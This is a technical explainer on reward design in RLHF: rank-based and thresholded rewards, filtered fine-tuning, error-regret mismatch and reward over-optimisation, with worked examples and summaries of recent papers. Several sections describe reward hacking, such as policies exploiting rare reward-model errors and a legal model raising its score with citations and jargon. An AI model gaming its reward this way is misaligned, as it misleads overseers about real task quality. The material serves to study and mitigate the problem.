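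A developer can make training depend only on the order of the rewards by converting them to ranks first. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's reward with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats. No strictly increasing transformation of the original reward changes this share. Maximising the average share maximises the win rate against the reference policy, as measured by the reward model. Converting to ranks discards the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so a response that narrowly beats 90 per cent of the others gets the same reward as one that beats them by a wide margin.

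Balashankar and colleagues then transform the ranks to suit how the developer will select responses. The transformation stretches the differences near the top if users will see the best of several responses, and near the bottom if an attacker will look for the worst. Compared with the best existing methods, this raised win rates by up to 3 per cent for helpfulness and 8 per cent for summaries when the model kept the best response, and by up to 5 per cent for harmlessness when an attacker kept the worst. Another model supplied the judgements in these tests.

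### Reasons to discard information

Reward models make errors, and a threshold can keep some of them out of training. If a graded reward were always accurate and measured the real goal, a developer would have little reason to threshold it. Suppose two responses are equally good but the reward model scores them 0.7 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, training on the scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 7.4. With a pass mark of 0.5, both responses pass, so their relative probabilities do not change.

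Thresholding makes errors worse when scores are near the pass mark. If two responses score 0.69 and 0.71 and the pass mark is 0.7, the graded reward changes their relative probabilities by a factor of 1.2, while the pass/fail reward changes them by a factor of about 22,000. Thresholding reduces noise only if few responses score close to the pass mark.

A pass mark also removes the incentive to pursue extreme scores, which can lead to over-optimisation, the subject of the next section. If a flaw in the reward model gives a bad response a score of 2 when good ones score 1, the graded reward with β = 0.1 favours the bad response by a factor of 22,000. With a pass mark of 0.7, the bad response still passes but is not favoured over the good ones.

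Wang and colleagues soften the pass mark instead of using a hard one. Their reward is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r is the Bradley-Terry reward and r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that y beats the reference response. Well below r_ref it rises in step with r, and well above it is almost flat. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference policy conditioned on the response winning that comparison, so the method has the same form as the filtered model, with a probability of passing in place of a certain pass or fail.

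They trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and, separately, to be harmless. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at about the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt, and for harmlessness they used stock refusals as the reference. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original in both cases, at every distance from the starting model. It produced fewer very high rewards but also fewer very low ones, and the trained model relied less on formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. Subtracting r_ref without applying the curve made no difference, as expected from the table of harmless transformations. Applying the curve with a reference value of zero for every prompt made results worse.

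The transformation also helps when a response has to meet two standards. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each standard, while another has a 45 per cent chance on the first standard and a 99 per cent chance on the second. Their original rewards add up to the same total. If the judgements are independent, the sums of their transformed rewards correspond to their chances of meeting both standards, which are 81 per cent for the first response and 45 per cent for the other.

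### Training only on responses that pass

Filtered fine-tuning uses pass/fail results without an explicit reward. The developer generates responses, discards those that fail, and trains the model to imitate the rest by ordinary supervised learning. If the responses come from the reference policy, the training data are samples from the filtered model. With enough data and a flexible enough model, one round of filtered fine-tuning therefore reaches the same policy that KL-penalised training approaches as β goes to zero.

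When the policy class is too small to contain the filtered model, the two methods can produce very different policies. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last tokens match. In the restricted class, the last token's probabilities can depend only on the middle token. The reference policy passes about 35 per cent of the time. With unlimited data, filtered fine-tuning would find the policy in the class that best imitates the filtered model. That policy passes only 39 per cent of the time but keeps much of the variety. KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 puts 97 per cent of the probability on the sequence 0, 0, 0, so the resulting policy nearly always passes but rarely produces any other correct answer. The example is far simpler than a language model, so it shows how variety can collapse, but not how often small values of β cause this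 in practice.

Developers can also repeat filtered fine-tuning, drawing new responses from the current model at each step. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what this maximises. Let p now be the current model's probability of passing on a prompt. Then

∇ log p = ∇p / p = E[∇ log π(y|x) | y passes].

The right-hand side is the average supervised training step on a passing response, so filtered fine-tuning follows the gradient of the logarithm of the pass probability, p. REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method, follows the gradient of p itself. GRPO, a popular method that compares responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, approximately follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). The table shows the weight each method gives to a small increase in p.

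| Current pass probability | REINFORCE | Filtered fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |

Suppose a model can raise its pass probability either from 1 to 2 per cent on one question or from 50 to 60 per cent on another. Filtered fine-tuning favours the first improvement because it doubles the probability, while the other two methods favour the second. The weight of 100 assumes the developer keeps sampling until a response passes. If the developer instead samples eight responses per question and skips the training step when all eight fail, the weight at 1 per cent falls to about 7.7.

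If the model can learn to pass every time on every question, all three objectives have the same optimum. Davis and Recht compare choosing between them to choosing between hinge and logistic loss, and see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain pass probability. They also point out that these methods can make progress only if the model or the developer can produce a correct answer.

### Pass/fail against graded rewards

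Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured how much thresholding hurts performance on an image task, in which a model draws a box around an object. The graded reward is the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. They also trained models on pass/fail versions of this reward, using TailRL's form for binary rewards. The table shows the approximate share of test images on which each model exceeded each of three levels of overlap.

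| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass mark of 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Graded | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each pass/fail model did as well as the graded one up to its own pass mark and worse above it. Generating more attempts during training did not close the gap. The score in this task is an exact measure of the goal, so thresholding had no errors to remove.

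Strict pass marks can also leave a model with almost nothing to learn from. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 responses passed, and responses that met about 90 per cent of the grading criteria got the same zero as the worst ones. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. With six responses per prompt, at most 21 of the 1,000 groups provided any signal. Graded versions of the reward were above zero for 62 per cent of responses. If the pass mark is too low, every response in a group may pass, and that group provides no signal either.

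When passes are common enough, the difference can be small. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using tools. A reward for partly matching the correct answer gave an average accuracy of 48.2 per cent on five benchmarks, against 48.0 per cent for a reward that required an exact match. In *R3S* (2026), which rewards translations of mathematical problems, the pass/fail version did slightly better, at 47.4 per cent against 46.8. A translation passed if the model solved the translated problem at least once. The paper attributes the result to pass/fail being a more robust signal than the share of attempts that succeed when there are few attempts per problem.

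*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) argues for a pass/fail reward for factual accuracy. In its examples, a model trained on a continuous factuality score gave vaguer answers, while one trained on a pass/fail check for errors kept more detail. These are selected examples rather than measurements, and a vague answer with no errors would also pass the check. But once an answer has no detectable errors, making it vaguer doesn't increase the pass/fail reward.

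*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards when passes are rare and the grade measures the actual goal. It describes pass/fail rewards as adequate when some responses in a group pass and others fail. A developer can check the pass rate before training, but it is harder to know whether a higher grade will still mean a better response after training has changed the model's outputs.

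## When optimisation moves away from the data

A rule learned from a coupon experiment chooses between two actions, and the data contain many examples of both. A language model can produce far more responses than any set of comparisons could include, so training can shift the model towards responses that hardly appear in the reward model's data. The scores for those responses may be badly wrong even if the reward model is accurate on average.

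### A rare response with a large error

Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference policy produces one response with probability 0.0001. That response has a true reward of −2 but a fitted reward of 10. Every other response has a true and fitted reward of 0. The reward model's mean absolute error over the reference policy's responses is then 0.0001 × 12 = 0.0012.

With β = 1, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the bad response a weight of 0.0001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 and all the other responses a combined weight of 0.9999. The policy therefore produces the bad response 69 per cent of the time.

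| β | Probability of the bad response | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 0.73 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 69% | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 10 | −2 |

The error would be hard to detect from the preference data. If each comparison uses two responses from the reference policy, about one in 5,000 includes the bad response, and a set of 1,000 comparisons has an 82 per cent chance of not including it. Even with unlimited data, the error adds only about 0.0017 to the average logistic loss.

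For coupons, regret was never more than the average error, because the firm applied its rule to the same kinds of customers as those in its data. Here the developer measures the error on the reference policy's responses, but the trained policy produces different ones. Its average error is

E_π|r̂ − r| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r|].

If a fair coin decides who gets a coupon, the corresponding ratio is at most 2, because a rule can at most raise the probability of an action from one half to one. For the bad response the ratio is about 6,900, so an average error of 0.0012 becomes one of 8.3.

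### What a low average error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. They divide the average error by the range of the true reward, and measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given error ε and regret L, they call a data distribution safe if every reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

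Their positive result is that if every response has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe for any L above zero. How small depends on the rarest response. For a single prompt, the condition that Lukas Fluri gives in a summary of the paper amounts to

ε < (L/√2) · (probability of the rarest response).

In the example, the true reward has a range of 2, so the error on this scale is 0.0006. If no response is rarer than the bad one, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an error below 0.000007, about 85 times smaller. The condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. It cannot realistically be met for language models, because individual responses are so improbable. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and many responses are even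 rarer.

The converse result fixes ε first. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least L, and its responses have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can then give those responses the highest scores and score everything else correctly. Its average error stays low, but the bad policy becomes optimal. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, no data distribution is safe, because the data cannot cover all of them well. With ε = 0.01, a hundred styles of harmful answer are enough. One style Fluri suggests is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

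Regularisation, such as a KL penalty, only partly solves the problem. If the error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But for any fixed error and penalty, the trained policy can still have high regret if the worst responses are rare enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that this can also happen in RLHF when the comparisons are drawn from the reference policy itself.

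The penalty does increase the reward error needed for a rare response to dominate. At β = 1, a response with reference probability p gets more than half of the policy's probability only if its fitted reward exceeds the others' by about log(1/p), which is 9.2 in the example and 69 for a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The proof allows errors that large. If the developer limits fitted rewards to a range of 10, training at β = 1 can multiply a response's probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a single response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ stays negligible. However, many rare responses can share the same flaw, and a style with a total probability of 0.0001 behaves just like the single response in the example.

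These are worst-case results, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri calls them weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

### What training reaches in practice

The example describes the optimal policy, which a real training run may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual way to train a language model against a reward. These methods weight each response's score by the policy's current probability of producing that response. The paper proves that errors on initially rare responses barely change the policy within a limited training time. In a simple version of its model, the time a response needs to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its initial probability, so one that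 starts at 0.0001 takes about a thousand times as long as one that starts at 0.1. This protection against errors weakens quickly with longer training, and the proof assumes simplified policies and exact gradients.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many samples involves no such delay. The bad response in the example appears and is chosen 0.16 per cent of the time with 16 samples, and 63 per cent of the time with 10,000.

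Training can also be slow when the reward model ranks responses perfectly. A policy gradient method raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers that of the rest. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, the policy learns slowly, even if the scores are in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the reward variance as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order (reward variance)^(−1/3), so the minimum time grows tenfold if the variance is a thousand times smaller.

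They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. An existing reward model served as the true reward. They normalised the six models' scores to the same scale. The table shows correlations with the increase in reward after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Increase in fitted reward | Increase in true reward |
|---|---|---|
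| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues built one of the six models to be perfectly accurate but have a low variance, and with so few models it strongly influences the correlations. The combined measure predicted the true reward best, which makes sense because a high variance speeds up learning towards whatever the model scores highly. With longer training on the imperfect models, the true reward could fall, and it levelled off sooner than when training used the true reward itself.

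Some reward model errors help training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a more common one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. Training on the true rewards first moves the policy to the response with 0.8, where it stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives that response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained model?

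Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, which measures how often the model scores the better response higher in a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known benchmark is RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

Scores on *RewardBench 2* predict how well a reward model picks among sampled responses, but they are less informative about how well it trains a policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models and used each to pick the best of 16 responses. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. They then trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores gave some warning of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar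 policies. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Picking from 16 responses requires only a correct ranking and keeps the policy close to its starting point, while the results of training depend on the policy as well as the reward model.

Later studies mostly agree. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also ignored ranking mistakes in which all the worse responses still scored below the policy's average, since training would not favour those responses anyway. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not help consistently, so rare responses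 do not seem to be the main reason benchmarks predict poorly in these tests.

A benchmark closer to the intended task may better predict how trained policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared its own cultural-awareness benchmark with an existing multilingual one, using 17 reward models. The new benchmark explained over 60 per cent of the variation in the trained policies' results, while the existing one explained less than 10 per cent. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, also claim that their benchmark of individual users' preferences is strongly linked to results after training. But the rank correlation was only 0.37 across six reward models, which could easily arise by chance.

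Another proposal is to check a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language-model judges that explain their verdicts before giving them. The judges were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with one improved, while a policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward kept rising. The second judge had more often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because of its bullet points. Across all the judges in the study, accuracy correlated with the trained policies' results at 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for a score that also required the right reasons.

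That contrast depends heavily on the judge whose policy collapsed. For the other six judges, the published figures give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking reasons may still help detect the occasional disastrous judge, which accuracy did not reveal here.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. The judges rated creative writing and were trained to imitate a larger reference judge. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating from the reference judge. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy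 than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent accuracy.

The reference judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. A different model compared the resulting stories and chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear advantage. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reversal may have nothing to do with reasoning.

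### Over-optimisation since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the general pattern, called over-optimisation, in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As a policy's KL distance K from the reference grew, its gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K, then fell while the fitted reward kept rising. They found no equally clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects over-optimisation.

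Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL distance K can then gain at most σ√(2K) over the reference. The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. If any response can answer any prompt, the achievable gain therefore grows roughly like

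√(min{K, log M}).

A developer should let K grow with log M, since letting it grow faster adds risk but little possible gain. The gain rises very slowly with more data. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, and a curve in √M explained 80 per cent. These results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so the test does not cover how training changes a model's outputs.

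*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward does not always rise and then fall. It may also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model learned to raise its score for surface features such as citations and legal jargon from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

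Raychev and colleagues also saw declines, which began sooner in larger policies. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their peak when training ended at about step 460. This fits the idea that a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses faster, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

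In the same study, a weaker penalty led to a higher peak rating. With a verdict-only judge, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak from 357 to 1,122 points. Highly rated writing could still be repetitive. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best-rated policy began with the same line.

The size of the reward model also matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Policies trained with the smallest model raised their scores mainly by writing longer answers, while those trained with the largest kept their answers about the same length and did best on a test of general helpfulness.

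### Collecting comparisons where the policy goes

The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements of the trained policy's responses. In the example, the trained policy produces the bad response 69 per cent of the time, so about 43 per cent of comparisons between two of its responses would be between the bad response and a different one. A hundred comparisons would therefore include about 43 of this kind, enough to expose the error. Getting 43 from the reference policy would take about 215,000 comparisons.

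New data correct only the reward model errors that the policy has already exposed, and the next round of training may expose others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

Experiments support matching the data to the policy. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. Training only on the policy's responses raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 59 to 66 per cent and doubled the reward variance, but lowered accuracy on the existing dataset's responses from 76 to 63 per cent. Reward models that were accurate only on the existing dataset trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

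*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found something similar with health questions. A reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when the comparisons used responses from a much stronger model. Combining the two raised the win rate to 30.7 per cent but left the score on a more objective health benchmark unchanged. The stronger model's responses may therefore have mainly helped the reward model predict the judge's preferences, since the same judge supplied the training preferences and determined the win rates.

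A developer can also choose comparisons to serve the final objective instead of sampling from the current policy. Shi and colleagues showed that the policy's value depends on the error in reward gaps between responses the final policy would produce. A sampling scheme can give those pairs more weight, but the developer has to keep adjusting it because the final policy is not known in advance. Even then, online DPO may not match RLHF. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses a design that compares every pair within a small set of responses and restricts the policy to that set. This design reaches the best possible growth rate in their model, but they did not test it on a language model.

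### Coverage and pessimism

Other remedies work with the data the developer already has. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the fitted one. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* by the fitted reward,

regret ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The first term is large if the reward model scores the best policy's responses too low, and the second is large if it scores the trained policy's responses too high. A coverage condition limits both terms by capping how many times more common any response can be under either policy than in the data. If the cap is 100, an average error of 0.0012 can add at most 0.12 to each term.

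A KL penalty does not enforce such a limit, because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio. The policy in the example is at a KL distance of 5.7 from the reference, yet it makes the bad response 6,900 times as common. Choosing the best of about 820 samples gives the same distance by the usual formula, but it cannot make any response more than 820 times as common, and it would choose the bad one only 8 per cent of the time.

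Coverage matters for prompts too. Malik and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on prompts from a different source than the policy's.

With pessimism, the data need to cover good responses but not everything the trained policy might produce. The developer replaces the fitted reward with a lower confidence limit, which is far below the estimate for responses with little data. If this limit is never above the true reward, the second term cannot be positive, and regret depends only on how far the limit falls below the true reward for the best policy's responses. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary maximum-likelihood reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds under a coverage condition.

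In the example, a lower limit of −3 for the rare response would make it rarer than before. Pessimism would do the same to a rare response that really deserved its reward of 10, so it gives up some possible improvements in exchange for safety.

Reliable confidence limits are hard to calculate for a large neural network, so a common substitute is to fit several reward models and penalise responses on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles or other pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If all the reward models overrate the same response, their agreement makes the score look reliable.
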